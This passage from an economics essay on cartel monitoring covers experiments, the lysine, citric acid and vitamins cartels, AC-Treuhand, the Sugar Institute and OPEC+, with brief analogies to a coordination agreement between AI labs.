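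Threats had the largest effect in the version with chat only at the start. Players who received an explicit threat of a low price were 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Those who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, although some may have planned to cooperate anyway. Players who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely to cheat, but their promises had no clear effect on the players who received them. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, likewise reports that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel would behave.

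All this fits the theory well, but the results for renegotiation fit it only partly. Players who could talk after a defection tended to forgive it, as the theory predicts. Among players whose partner had cheated, 65% still chose the high price in the second period if they could talk again, compared with 45% if they couldn't. Yet cheating was less common when players could talk again. Cooper and Kühn think this is because victims could tell the cheat off, which they did in 57% of cases. Cheats apologised in nearly half.

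In the later games, cheating on an agreement earned 35 points more on average than keeping it, even after punishments, yet most players kept their word. But 35 points was worth only 27 cents, and players might easily have cared more about avoiding a stranger's anger. That anger would matter much less to a company with millions at stake.

But real cartels do seem to value personal ties. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, studied 41 international cartels fined by the European Commission. They quote the chairman of a cement exporters' committee, who thought close personal contacts were probably the greatest advantage of membership. Members of the 41 cartels also put a lot of effort into collecting data on one another, so they evidently didn't rely on trust alone.

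### Fines between members

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups that could penalise individual members without starting a price war. Players shared a resource that anyone could overuse, such as a fishery. In some groups, members could only talk, once or repeatedly. In others, they could only sanction one another, and in a third set they talked once and could then sanction one another repeatedly. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that groups can govern themselves without an outside enforcer.

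A later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016), found that talk and informal agreements worked significantly better than letting players punish one another. The paper noted that earlier studies in which punishment helped had used very simple payoffs, where each contribution was worth the same as the last. With more realistic payoffs, punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not players could also talk. This is in tension with the importance of threats in Cooper and Kühn's results. The power to fine may add little because people who deal with one another repeatedly can already punish a cheat by no longer cooperating.

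### When any member can turn the others in

Outside enforcement can make cartel members distrust one another. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess to the authorities escapes the fine, so each must worry that another will confess first. But in many places customers can still sue the confessing member for damages, which may discourage confessions.

Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*, tested this trade-off with students in Düsseldorf. Groups of three firms set prices between 101 and 110, with costs of 100. They could communicate only if all three agreed to, and doing so made them a cartel. Any member could report the cartel for a fee of one point. If nobody did, the authority still had a 15% chance of discovering it each round. The students played about ten rounds with fines alone, then about ten in which an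 exposed cartel would almost certainly owe damages too. The damages built up for as long as the cartel lasted.

Cartel members informed on one another much less often when they could chat freely. With fines alone, members who could exchange only price proposals reported their cartel 46% of the time, and no cartel outlasted the round in which it formed. Members who could chat freely reported theirs 10% of the time, and their cartels lasted 6.6 rounds on average.

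The threat of damages discouraged players from forming cartels. The share willing to start one fell from 62% to 39% with price proposals and from 58% to 23% with chat. The few cartels that did form seemed to last longer, but there were too few to test the difference. Members also reported them less often, but this drop didn't show up when Bodnar and colleagues compared separate groups that had started with and without damages.

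Prices didn't always fall when there were fewer cartels. Average prices fell when players could only exchange proposals, but rose slightly when they could chat, from 105.9 to 107.0, though the evidence for that rise is weak. Some groups had talked once and then kept the price up without talking again, so there was no new cartel to report. One player proposed "Always 110, no more communication and no reports."

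Bodnar and colleagues also ran sessions in which the first member to confess owed no damages and the other two owed the full amount. With that protection, damages no longer discouraged confessions, and the two policies reinforced each other.

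## Case files: the lysine, citric acid and vitamins cartels

In the 1990s the main producers of lysine, citric acid and vitamins secretly agreed, within each industry, how much each firm could sell, and they compared their sales figures. They also arranged compensation sales, in which members bought from others that had sold less than their agreed amount.

The lysine cartel is the best documented of the three. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) describes its history meeting by meeting. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (Kanne, 2000), the appeals court opinion that upheld two executives' convictions, gives another account based on trial testimony and secret recordings.

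### A newcomer with the biggest plant

Lysine is an amino acid that feed makers add to pig and chicken feed. Before 1991 only three firms made it, Ajinomoto and Kyowa of Japan and Sewon of South Korea, and they were already fixing prices. In 1991 Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, opened a plant in Illinois that roughly doubled the world's capacity, and Cheil, another Korean firm, entered the market.

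The US price of lysine fell from $1.30 a pound in 1990 to $0.64 in July 1992, according to *Lysine* (Connor 1998). ADM reportedly spent 65 to 70 cents making each pound, so it was losing millions of dollars a month, but its Asian rivals were losing more on each ton. The Commission concluded that ADM had cut its price to push the others into an agreement that gave it a large quota. ADM replied that low prices were the only way for a newcomer to win customers. If the Commission is right, the price war was a bargaining tactic. It can't have been a punishment for cheating, because ADM and its rivals had no agreement yet.

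ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in June 1992 in Mexico City, which they chose partly to stay outside the reach of US antitrust law. They quickly agreed to raise the North American price to $1.05 by October and $1.20 by the end of the year. It took them another year and a half to agree on how much each firm could sell.

### Territories or tonnes

ADM wanted a limit on each member's worldwide sales. Kyowa had insisted on the "home-market principle", under which a local producer sells as much as it can in its own region. In September 1992 Ajinomoto, whose subsidiary Eurolysine was the only producer in Europe, also proposed limits based on local markets. Territories might not have been easier to police than worldwide limits. Foreign lysine in Europe could have come from a member breaking the agreement or from independent traders, who later shipped cheap American lysine there.

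*How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) surveys about 20 cartels, mostly using Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004. Almost all divided the market by sales quotas, customers or territories, and many froze members' shares from the previous one to three years. Freezing shares was hard in lysine because ADM had only just entered the market. Sewon wanted to base quotas on each firm's share of the previous year's sales, but Harrington points out that this would have encouraged members to overproduce. ADM's negotiator, Terrance Wilson, opposed assigning customers permanently because it would look suspicious.

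ADM demanded a third of the market. Ajinomoto doubted that ADM could make that much lysine, so in September 1992 ADM let Ajinomoto's staff, including an engineer, tour the plant. Harrington reports that one Ajinomoto representative tried to obtain a sample of the microbe that ADM used. AI labs would face a similar risk if they let competitors inspect their work.

The table compares the worldwide quotas that Ajinomoto and Kyowa proposed in July 1992 with those that the members later used for 1994.

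| Member | Proposed for 1992 (tonnes) | Quota for 1994 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 84,000 |
| ADM | 48,000 | 67,000 |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 46,000 |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 34,000 (disputed) |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 17,000 |

The Commission's account contradicts Harrington and Skrzypacz's description of the 1992 figures as an agreed allocation. ADM accepted its 48,000 tonnes, but Sewon objected to the basis of the plan and Cheil wanted 15,000 tonnes. A revised plan failed in August.

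The breakthrough came in October 1993, when ADM's vice chairman, Michael Andreas, met Ajinomoto's Kazutoshi Yamada in California. Andreas threatened to flood the market unless ADM could sell more than it had the year before. He then accepted less than a third of the market in return for a large part of its growth.

### Monthly reports and year-end purchases

In December 1993 the members agreed to report their sales by region to Ajinomoto within 15 days of the end of each month. They telephoned or mailed the figures to an Ajinomoto executive, Kanji Mimoto, who compiled them into a table for the cartel's quarterly meetings. If everyone reported honestly, an extra sale would appear in the figures within about six weeks. This delay is far shorter than the one of about three years that interest alone would allow in the earlier calculation.

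The members agreed to settle any differences from their quotas through compensation sales at the end of the year. Suppose that in 1994 ADM and Cheil sold exactly their quotas and the other three sold the amounts below. The quotas are real, but the sales figures are assumed.

| Member | Quota (tonnes) | Assumed sales (tonnes) | Year-end purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewon | 34,000 | 37,000 | Buys 3,000 |
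| Ajinomoto | 84,000 | 82,000 | Sells 2,000 to Sewon |
| Kyowa | 46,000 | 45,000 | Sells 1,000 to Sewon |

Now assume Sewon won its extra customers by charging $1.10 a pound and has to buy the 3,000 tonnes at the agreed US price of $1.20. It loses ten cents on every extra pound, or about $660,000 in total. If it had made the lysine itself for an assumed 70 cents a pound and kept the proceeds, it would have earned about $2.6 million on those sales. Mimoto testified that once the others guaranteed his company's sales volume, "lowering the price is very silly."

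The Commission's chronology records no year-end purchase of this kind in lysine. In January 1995 the members compared their 1994 sales with their quotas and decided the gaps were not excessive. The Commission found that their market shares at the end of 1994 almost exactly matched the agreed ones.

That is good evidence that the members kept to their market shares, but weaker evidence that any of them sold less lysine. They had expected the market to grow, and had set percentages as well as tonnages in case all five could sell more than planned. The Commission wrote that they treated their tonnages as minimums, and ADM said it had exceeded its allocation every year.

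### The fight over Sewon's quota

Under the December 1993 deal, Sewon's quota was either 34,000 or 37,000 tonnes, depending on whether Ajinomoto and Kyowa agreed to an audit of their 1992 sales. Sewon wanted a single accounting firm to audit all the members, but the Japanese companies wanted each to use its own accountants.

In May 1994 Ajinomoto said that Sewon was selling at a rate above 34,000 tonnes a year and would have to buy the excess from the others. Sewon answered that it had accepted 34,000 only on condition of an independent audit, so its quota was 37,000. In the example above, Sewon would have to buy 3,000 tonnes if its quota was 34,000 and nothing if it was 37,000. Members knew what Sewon had reported but still couldn't agree whether it had broken the deal.

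Sewon was also expanding its plant. In August it demanded 50,000 tonnes for 1995, and ADM threatened another price war. Sewon then stopped submitting its sales figures for a time. At a meeting in Zurich in October, ADM threatened to raise its sales in Korea from 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and to push the world price down to $1.30 a kilogram, less than half the agreed US price. It also hinted that Sewon, financially the weakest member, could become a takeover target. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon and asked who its second-largest shareholder was.

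Sewon later lowered its demand to 46,000 tonnes. Ajinomoto offered 40,000 and promised to buy the other 6,000 and sell them under its own brand, but Sewon refused. In January 1995 the other four set their quotas without Sewon, which agreed only to respect the price and keep reporting its sales. Sewon stopped supplying figures early that year, and by April it was selling more than the share the others had assigned it. The others protested and estimated its sales themselves, but the Commission doesn't describe them starting the price war they had threatened.

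Sewon had some reason to doubt the threat, because a price war would also hurt the companies that started it. Ajinomoto itself had warned Sewon in December that everyone would lose money in one. An earlier threat had been more effective. In November 1992 Eurolysine told Sewon to limit its European sales to 6,000 tonnes a year or face an anti-dumping complaint, which asks a government to penalise imports for being too cheap, and Sewon agreed. A complaint would have hurt Sewon without lowering anyone else's price, so it would have cost Eurolysine much less than a price war.

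### Citric acid, the model for lysine

ADM's executives had borrowed most of the lysine scheme from the citric acid cartel. Since 1991 ADM had been colluding with four other makers of citric acid, an ingredient in food, drinks and cleaning products. When Cheil joined the lysine quotas in March 1994, Wilson explained that they would work almost exactly like the citric acid arrangement.

The five citric acid producers set their quotas as market shares, based on average sales over the previous three years. Haarmann and Reimer had 32%, ADM 26.3%, Jungbunzlauer 23%, Hoffmann-La Roche 13.7% and Cerestar 5%. Each month the other four reported their sales to an executive at Roche, who added Roche's own figure and telephoned the results back.

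Roche therefore saw everyone else's numbers before it gave its own, as Harrington and Skrzypacz note, which would have made it easier for Roche to misstate its figure without arousing suspicion. But independent Swiss auditors checked the cartel's reported sales, a safeguard that the lysine producers struggled to agree on. ADM told Ajinomoto in 1993 that the audits were annual.

Compensation sales took place the following year. At a November 1991 meeting, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and Harrington and Skrzypacz think the purchase probably happened. They also report that each member's production stayed very close to the plan.

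The three cartels had similar designs, and copying explains at least part of the resemblance. ADM belonged to both the lysine and citric acid cartels, and Roche to both the citric acid and vitamins cartels. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than three independent inventions would be for the view that the designs were a response to the secrecy of prices and sales.

### Vitamins: planning for the year and correcting during it

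The vitamins cartel was a group of agreements covering different vitamins. Roche and BASF belonged to several of them, alongside firms such as Rhône-Poulenc, Takeda and Daiichi. Members of the vitamin B2 agreement met every quarter to compare market shares with quotas and adjusted their sales to match the quotas, according to a passage that Harrington and Skrzypacz quote from the Commission's decision. They could therefore correct a gap before it grew large enough to require a purchase.

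The vitamin C producers drew up detailed sales plans for their most important customers. They estimated each customer's total needs for the year, reported what it was paying and under what kind of contract, and agreed how many tonnes each producer would supply in 1991. Coca-Cola alone needed more than 1,000 tonnes a year, and the producers agreed how to divide its orders and what prices to quote. Stigler had predicted that cheats would offer secret discounts to a few large buyers, and the producers planned most carefully for those buyers.

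Some quotas changed on a schedule. In 1992, Roche and BASF, the only suppliers of beta carotene, agreed that BASF's 21% share could rise by one percentage point a year, up to a cap of 30% in 2001. BASF's share could vary between regions as long as the overall quota held. In vitamin B2, Roche let BASF's share grow from 35% in 1990 to 38% by 1994. A member that can count on gradual growth has less reason to fight the others for market share, as ADM had done in lysine.

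The vitamin E producers used purchases between members to deal with an unexpected change in demand. Rhône-Poulenc's quota was 16% of the whole market. In 1994 demand for vitamin E for people rose quickly, and Rhône-Poulenc could keep its share only by selling more for animal feed. The other producers let it take up to 21% of the feed market and promised to buy from it if its overall share still fell below 16%. Roche bought from it in 1996, and both Roche and BASF did in 1997. These purchases worked more like insurance than a penalty for overselling, so Rhône-Poulenc didn't have to cut its prices to defend its share.

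### Why tonnes mattered more than prices

All three cartels fixed prices as well, but prices were much harder to check. Industrial buyers negotiated privately, received different rebates, and could lie about rival offers to get a discount. Andreas worried about such lies, so he and Yamada discussed a quick way for producers to verify each other's quotes. Some vitamin makers set a target price and a lower floor price, and Harrington guesses that only a price below the floor counted as a violation.

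Members could also undercut an agreed price increase by taking orders at the old price before announcing the new one, as Sewon accused Eurolysine of doing with big customers. Andreas pointed out that ADM's agents had no discretion over prices, while the Asian producers relied on agents who made their own deals. Members would have had to watch all those agents to police prices, but a company's monthly sales could be summarized in a few regional totals.

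A low price was also poor evidence of cheating. In December 1993 lysine sold in Europe for 5.00 German marks a kilogram instead of the agreed 5.30, although the producers noted that they had all limited their sales.

Sales quotas also reduced each firm's incentive to cut prices. In late 1992 the lysine producers had agreed on prices but not on a full set of quotas, and the price collapsed the following spring. Executives testified that the missing quotas caused the collapse, because each firm could still gain sales by underbidding. When Sewon offered in Zurich to cooperate on prices alone, the others answered that talking about prices was meaningless without a deal on quantities.

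Quotas work best when all the firms sell the same product. Harrington describes how the makers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, charged 10% more for a 28-inch electrode than for a standard 24-inch one, and 40% more for a 30-inch one. Showa Denko then introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the 28-inch price. Its rivals saw this as cheating by offering better quality, and demanded that it either charge the 30-inch price or withdraw the product. Showa Denko withdrew it. Another cartel, in carbon and graphite parts, required members to tell the others about any "technically new design" before quoting a price for it.

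### False figures

Some lysine producers misreported their sales, unlike the patient members in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, who report truthfully. Cheil told the Commission that it had always understated its sales. In 1994, for example, it reported selling 8,951 tonnes in Europe when the true figure was 9,689, a shortfall of about 8%. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo contained the instruction "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." ADM also said it had lied to the others about its prices and sales.

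Cheil and ADM had a motive to exaggerate, because they were seeking lower fines by arguing that they had never really carried out the agreement. The Commission replied that the reported figures seemed acceptable when compared with each producer's own data on the total market. But such a check can easily miss small lies. Cheil's missing 738 tonnes were only about 0.3% of the 245,000 tonnes that the members expected the world market to reach that year, well within the usual error of a market forecast.

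### How each cartel ended

The lysine cartel ended on 27 June 1995, when the FBI raided the offices of ADM and of Ajinomoto's and Sewon's American subsidiaries. The members had already scheduled their next meeting for 7 July in the Cayman Islands. Sewon later claimed that its resistance had led to the cartel's collapse, and the agreement had weakened before the raids. The minimum price for Europe had fallen from 4.80 marks in January to 4.25 in April, although the members blamed part of the decline on exchange rates and traders. But they were still meeting and fixing prices, and four of the five were still reporting their sales. Nobody can know how long the cartel would have lasted without the raids.

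The citric acid cartel also ended in mid-1995. The FBI's informant at ADM had recorded conversations about citric acid as well as lysine, so the raid probably ended both cartels. Competition from producers outside the cartel may also have contributed, since the five members made only about 60% of the world's citric acid. ADM pleaded guilty in the United States in 1996 and paid $70 million for lysine and $30 million for citric acid. The Commission later fined it €39.7 million over citric acid, according to Times Higher Education (2006).

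Some of the vitamin agreements lasted until 1999. By then Rhône-Poulenc was cooperating with the US Justice Department under its leniency programme. Roche and BASF pleaded guilty that May.

Before the authorities stepped in, the most serious trouble in the lysine cartel came from new factories. ADM started a price war to win a quota that matched its plant's capacity, and Sewon left the quota system because it was expanding. Harrington describes a similar case in choline chloride, another feed additive, where the producer Chinook built a new plant, demanded a larger share and left the cartel. Better monitoring would not have prevented any of this, because these firms said openly that they wanted to sell more.

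### Caught cartels and interested witnesses

Harrington warns that all his examples come from cartels that authorities discovered and successfully prosecuted. These may have been the less effective cartels, or the easiest to prove. A cartel that kept few records, or whose members never quarrelled, would be less likely to appear in the files.

The lysine cartel, at least, was exposed because an executive tried to hide his own embezzlement, not because the cartel was failing. The FBI came to ADM in 1992 because Mark Whitacre, the head of its lysine business, had invented a story about a Japanese saboteur to cover up his theft. When the lie was about to be discovered, he confessed to it and agreed to inform on the price-fixing instead. He was an unreliable informant who failed polygraph tests and kept stealing from ADM while he worked for the FBI.

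Whitacre also took an active part in the cartel he was recording. He was ADM's only representative at the August 1994 meeting, and he made the threat of a price war there while working as an FBI informant. ADM argued that he had exaggerated its role for his own purposes. The Commission replied that he had acted in line with company policy, since ADM had been colluding before he became an informant and his superior was equally involved.

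The companies' own evidence has gaps too. Ajinomoto was the first to give the Commission evidence of the cartel, but the Commission found that it had held back information about the two years before ADM joined. ADM, which faced no fine for those years, readily supplied material on them but didn't hand over records of its own meetings that it had already given to the US authorities. After the raid, Ajinomoto began destroying documents at its Tokyo office. Its internal reports of the first meetings with ADM survived only because Mimoto had overlooked the papers he kept at home.

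## Outside firms and trade associations that kept cartels' books

In the lysine and citric acid cartels, members trusted a competitor to add up everyone's sales figures honestly. Other cartels gave the job to an outsider that sold nothing in their market.

An outsider can inspect a cartel member's invoices without using them to win that member's customers. It can collect every member's figures and share only the total, and it can store incriminating papers away from the members' offices. When members quarrel over quotas, it can suggest a compromise without seeking sales for itself.

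Suppose five firms have agreed to take a fifth of a market each. One month firm A sells 18,000 tonnes, and the intermediary reports that the five sold 100,000 tonnes in total. A knows that its share was only 18% and that at least one rival sold too much, but it can't tell which. The intermediary can, so it could name any firm that oversold without showing A anyone else's records. If there were only two firms, the total wouldn't keep their sales private, because A could subtract its own sales to get its rival's exact figure.

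### AC-Treuhand's work for the chemical makers

Organic peroxides are explosive chemicals used to make plastics and rubber. In 1971 Europe's three main producers signed a contract to preserve their market shares and coordinate price increases. Their cartel lasted 29 years, longer than any other the authorities had uncovered, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003). By 1999 it covered more than 90% of a European market worth €250 million a year.

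For most of that time, a department of Fides, a trust company in Zurich, handled the cartel's administration. The European Commission's *Entscheidung der Kommission vom 10. Dezember 2003* (2003), the full decision in the case, explains that the department's managers bought it in 1993 and that it became AC-Treuhand. It ordinarily ran trade associations and compiled market statistics, so its dealings with chemical companies may not have looked odd to an outsider.

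AC-Treuhand worked under agency agreements with all three producers. The Court of First Instance's *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008) lists the firm's tasks, which included collecting and processing data on each producer's business and sending back the results. It also stored the 1971 contract and booked rooms for meetings. It wrote the agreed market shares on "pink" and "red" papers that nobody could take out of its offices, and it reimbursed participants' travel costs so that the trips would leave no trace. AC-Treuhand's services also included auditing reported figures, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

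According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2005), the official summary of the case, the members arranged compensation or moved customers between producers when a producer's sales strayed from its share. The Commission also found that AC-Treuhand had mediated conflicts and proposed market shares, which goes well beyond bookkeeping. AC-Treuhand disputed parts of the Commission's account of its role.

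The audits and mediation could not make the producers agree on quotas. The cartel had a period of friction in 1992 and ended in 1999 after its members failed to settle new shares. A few months later Akzo, the largest producer, reported the cartel to the Commission in return for immunity. Keeping the papers in Zurich had made a raid less dangerous, but it could not prevent a member from reporting the cartel.

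AC-Treuhand also served two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives in products such as packaging, bottles and credit cards. The European Commission (2009) reported that the makers of tin stabilisers met at AC-Treuhand's offices every month, and the makers of a second group of additives met there every quarter. They took the main decisions in Zurich and worked out the details at meetings in individual countries. Swissinfo's *Ciba fined for role in EU price-fixing scheme* explains that the companies met in Switzerland, outside the European Union, to avoid EU officials, who can seize documents from offices inside the Union. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Commission turns up the heat on cartels*, AC-Treuhand also used coding systems.

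### Liable without selling anything

In 2003 the Commission fined the peroxide producers almost €70 million and AC-Treuhand €1,000. It kept AC-Treuhand's fine small because penalising a consultancy for its part in a cartel was fairly new, but it warned that later facilitators would pay much more.

AC-Treuhand appealed and lost in 2008. The court rejected the idea that a consultancy in its position was merely an accomplice whom the law could not punish. It held that such a firm can be held liable if it contributed to the cartel, even in a minor or passive role, and accepted the cartel's aims, at least tacitly. A firm counts as having accepted those aims if it could reasonably have foreseen what the members were doing and was ready to take the risk.

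The Commission fined AC-Treuhand again in 2009, for €348,000, over its work for the heat stabiliser cartels. AC-Treuhand argued that it had provided services to the cartels but had never joined an agreement, according to Lexgo's *Court of Justice confirmed that cartel facilitators can be liable*. It lost in the General Court in 2014 and in the EU's highest court in October 2015. Wired-Gov's *Antitrust* (2015) reports that the highest court confirmed that AC-Treuhand's service contract with the producers was itself an illegal agreement, which went further than the judgment on peroxides.

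Using an auditor from outside the industry therefore doesn't make an unlawful agreement safer. If a pacing agreement between AI labs broke EU competition law, a firm that knowingly verified it could be liable along with the labs.

### The Sugar Institute's rules

The Sugar Institute, a trade association, operated much more openly. Fourteen firms with nearly all U.S. cane sugar refining capacity founded it in December 1927, after several years of secret discounts and falling margins. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled against most of its practices.

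Much of what economists know about the Institute's private discussions comes from Louis Placé, a vice president of McCahan, a mid-sized refiner in Philadelphia. He wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930, for about six colleagues. He had strong opinions about how the Institute should work, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but he had little reason to hide the refiners' motives from his own company.

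The Institute never fixed prices or quotas. Members could charge what they liked, as long as they announced the price publicly and gave every customer the same terms. A public price cut gained a refiner almost nothing, because rivals often matched it within minutes and buyers knew to wait for them to respond. Only secret discounts could win customers, and the Institute's rules made them harder to hide.

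Almost any term of sale could conceal a secret price cut. A refiner could ship good sugar to a favoured customer and invoice it as water-damaged, so members had to report every sale of damaged sugar in detail. A broker who also ran a warehouse could undercharge for storage, so the Institute banned brokers from running warehouses. It also banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. Large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge because it was more convenient, and they were willing to pay the higher rail rate, but the Institute refused. The refiners gave up some efficient ways of doing business so that they could monitor one another more easily.

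The system seems to have worked. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, found that the refiners' margin as a share of price doubled within a year. Higher prices also attracted foreign refined sugar, which rose from less than 3% of American consumption in 1927 to almost 15% in 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched to foreign suppliers entirely.

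### Accusations, evidence and mild punishments

Members brought their suspicions to the Institute's meetings, where the accused could answer. Some accusations turned out to be misunderstandings. In March 1929, American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of giving a hidden discount by loading barges for free. Federal replied that it had sold the sugar "free on board", which it took to include loading.

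The Institute also hired investigators, who made mistakes of their own. One produced an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to Edgar, a Detroit broker that violated the storage rule. Placé concluded that the invoice only reflected Godchaux's bookkeeping method. He still believed that Edgar would end up selling the sugar, but the Institute insisted on proof, so it told its members that the accusation had been an error.

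The investigators caught real cheats too. The refiner Spreckels overpaid truckers, who then did some work "free" for certain customers. Another refiner, Arbuckle Brothers, knowingly sold to a shell company that fronted for Edgar. In most such cases, the refiner confessed, made excuses or blamed a broker, then stopped cheating, and the other refiners took no further action.

If the cheating continued, or a member broke a rule openly, the others usually copied the violation. When one refiner cut its rail charges to the cheaper barge rate, its rivals cut theirs to the same level. They rarely retaliated in other ways, such as by cutting the price of sugar. Placé's notes contain no case outside the South in which an individual violation led the refiners to abandon the agreement, even temporarily.

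Refiners in the South broke many rules at once. By June 1929 an investigator considered the Institute's code "dead in the water" in Texas. In November, California & Hawaiian (C&H), the third-largest refiner, threatened to ask for the code's complete suspension there.

This restraint is the opposite of what happens in Green and Porter's model, where firms start price wars to deter cheating even though they know nobody has cheated. The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. They could do this partly because they met every week and could ask what had happened. They also policed rules, not only prices. Matching a secret price cut after the sales are over does little to deter it, but matching can work when the violation is a lasting change in terms, such as a longer delivery period.

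A refiner that retaliated alone also risked looking like a cheat itself. When Godchaux responded to Colonial's storage violations by withholding its own records, the other refiners condemned it for acting in secret. The sales system may also have discouraged harsh punishment. Refiners sold through brokers who earned a commission on every sale, and it would have been hard to tell the brokers to ignore the rules during a price war and obey them again afterwards.

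### What members would let an outsider see

The Institute's staff replaced refiners' names with code letters and usually sent back only industry totals. On these terms, most members agreed to supply weekly figures for production, stocks and deliveries. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that anyone leaked an individual refiner's report.

Sales figures were more sensitive, because an unusually large total after a price change might point to a secret discount. American, with about a quarter of the market, refused to supply them, and its president told the others that its sales were nobody else's business. Several other refiners then stopped reporting. The Institute tried sharing the totals only with members that contributed, but large firms still gave away more than they learned. C&H pulled out in February 1930 because five others weren't reporting. By May only four southern refiners were left,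 and the Institute gave up. As firms dropped out, the total revealed more about those that remained, which gave them another reason to leave.

The Institute continued its reports on undelivered orders for longer, although it circulated each refiner's figures separately. Customers were supposed to take their sugar within 30 days, and a refiner with a large backlog was probably letting favoured buyers take delivery late. Because the reports were weekly, rivals could respond before the deadline passed.

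Genesove and Mullin found only one apparent case of deliberate misreporting. In January 1930 American and Spreckels admitted that they had accepted dummy delivery instructions from the grocery chain A&P and counted the orders as ready to ship. The Institute's own paperwork would not have revealed this, but National, the second-largest refiner, knew about it because A&P had tried the same thing with National. National threatened to stop reporting, and the others promised honest figures.

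The Institute could check original records, but it did so narrowly. It never audited refiners' self-reported production, delivery or sales figures. Outside accountants audited only the sugar that refiners stored in distant markets, and the firm the Institute chose, Haskins and Sells, admitted that it had no experience of such work. The refiners had qualified staff, but rivals would have doubted their independence. Godchaux even called an Institute employee biased, and barred him from its offices, after he reported that one of its customers had ties to warehouses.

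A member could also withdraw its permission for an audit. Godchaux did this in 1929, arguing that Colonial had not submitted to the same inspection. The Institute depended on its members for money and had little power over them, since expelling one took a two-thirds vote of the directors present. AC-Treuhand also worked for all the firms whose figures it handled, which gave it less reason to favour one producer but a business interest in keeping the cartel going.

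The refiners' later plans suggest they thought their earlier system lacked compulsory audits and penalties. In 1933, when the government was inviting industries to write their own codes, they proposed a board that could audit any member without asking permission. Violators would owe damages for breach of contract and could lose their government licence. The secretary of agriculture rejected the code because it did too little to protect consumers.

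### Which data competitors may exchange

Reporting only totals also had a legal advantage. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned an information exchange among hardwood producers, who reported the price and buyer of each sale every week to their association, which sent these details to every member. In 1925 it allowed an exchange among makers of maple flooring, whose association summarised or disguised each firm's costs, quantities and past prices and shared the results with the whole trade, including customers.

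The refiners showed their code to the Justice Department before they adopted it. William Donovan, the head of its antitrust division, had no objection but warned that the department might prosecute them later. The department sued in 1931. After losing in the district court, some refiners considered a new association that would circulate combined statistics on past prices and terms, within limits set by the court.

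American and European competition law still makes a broadly similar distinction. Firms can usually share old, aggregated and anonymous data, but recent figures for individual firms and plans for future prices or output are suspect because they help rivals coordinate or catch a cheat. The Sugar Institute's most useful report for enforcement, the weekly list of each refiner's undelivered orders, was recent and specific to each firm.

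American firms once had a more exact test, in guidance written for the health care industry that other industries also used. It protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five firms, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew that guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. Four leading AI labs could not have met the five-firm condition anyway, and three-month-old data would have been of limited use for catching a lab that was racing ahead.

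## OPEC: four decades of published quotas and overproduction

The Sugar Institute worked in the open until the Supreme Court stopped it. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, has less to fear from courts because its members are governments, and American judges have dismissed antitrust suits against it for that reason. It can publish its quotas openly, and within weeks anyone can look up roughly how much oil each member pumped.

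No court will enforce those quotas, however, so OPEC is a good test of how much monitoring can achieve by itself.

Five oil exporters founded OPEC in Baghdad in 1960, hoping to copy the way Texas limited its oil production. OPEC began to set formal quotas in 1982. In 2016 it formed a wider alliance, OPEC+, with Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers. OPEC had been losing market share to American shale producers and wanted to regain some control over prices, as Quint and Venditti explain in *The influence of OPEC+ on oil prices*.

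### How members watch one another

Members report their own production, but one that exceeds its quota has a reason to understate it. OPEC therefore judges compliance by "secondary sources", outside organisations such as the price-reporting firm Argus that make their own estimates. Most exported crude leaves by sea, and analysts can track the tankers, but oil that goes into storage or to a local refinery is harder to see.

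The estimates come out quickly. OPEC had published its August 2026 figures by 10 September, when the oil analyst Rory Johnston summarised them in *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)*. Oil pumped on 1 August therefore appeared in the figures within about six weeks, roughly the same lag as in the lysine cartel.

Output estimates can still mislead. According to Johnston, the main estimates showed the group's output rising by 627,000 barrels a day that August, but a footnote showed that Saudi production had fallen by 1.9 million, a drop the main total evidently left out.

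A committee of ministers reviews the figures. It meets every two months and can call extra meetings at any time, according to a June 2026 statement reproduced in Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. But OPEC+ has no system of fines, so the committee can do little more than remind members of their promises.

A country's capacity, the highest output it could sustain, is harder to measure than its actual output because unused capacity can't be tracked through tanker shipments. Members also want a high figure because it brings a larger quota. OPEC+ hired the American consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton to assess members' capacity for the 2027 quotas, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*.

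The plan made exceptions for three countries under sanctions. Argus reported that a non-American firm would assess capacity in Russia and Venezuela, and that Iran's capacity would be set at its average output from August to October 2026. Like Sewon's proposal for lysine quotas, the rule for Iran gives it a reason to produce as much as it can during the months that count.

### What the compliance figures show

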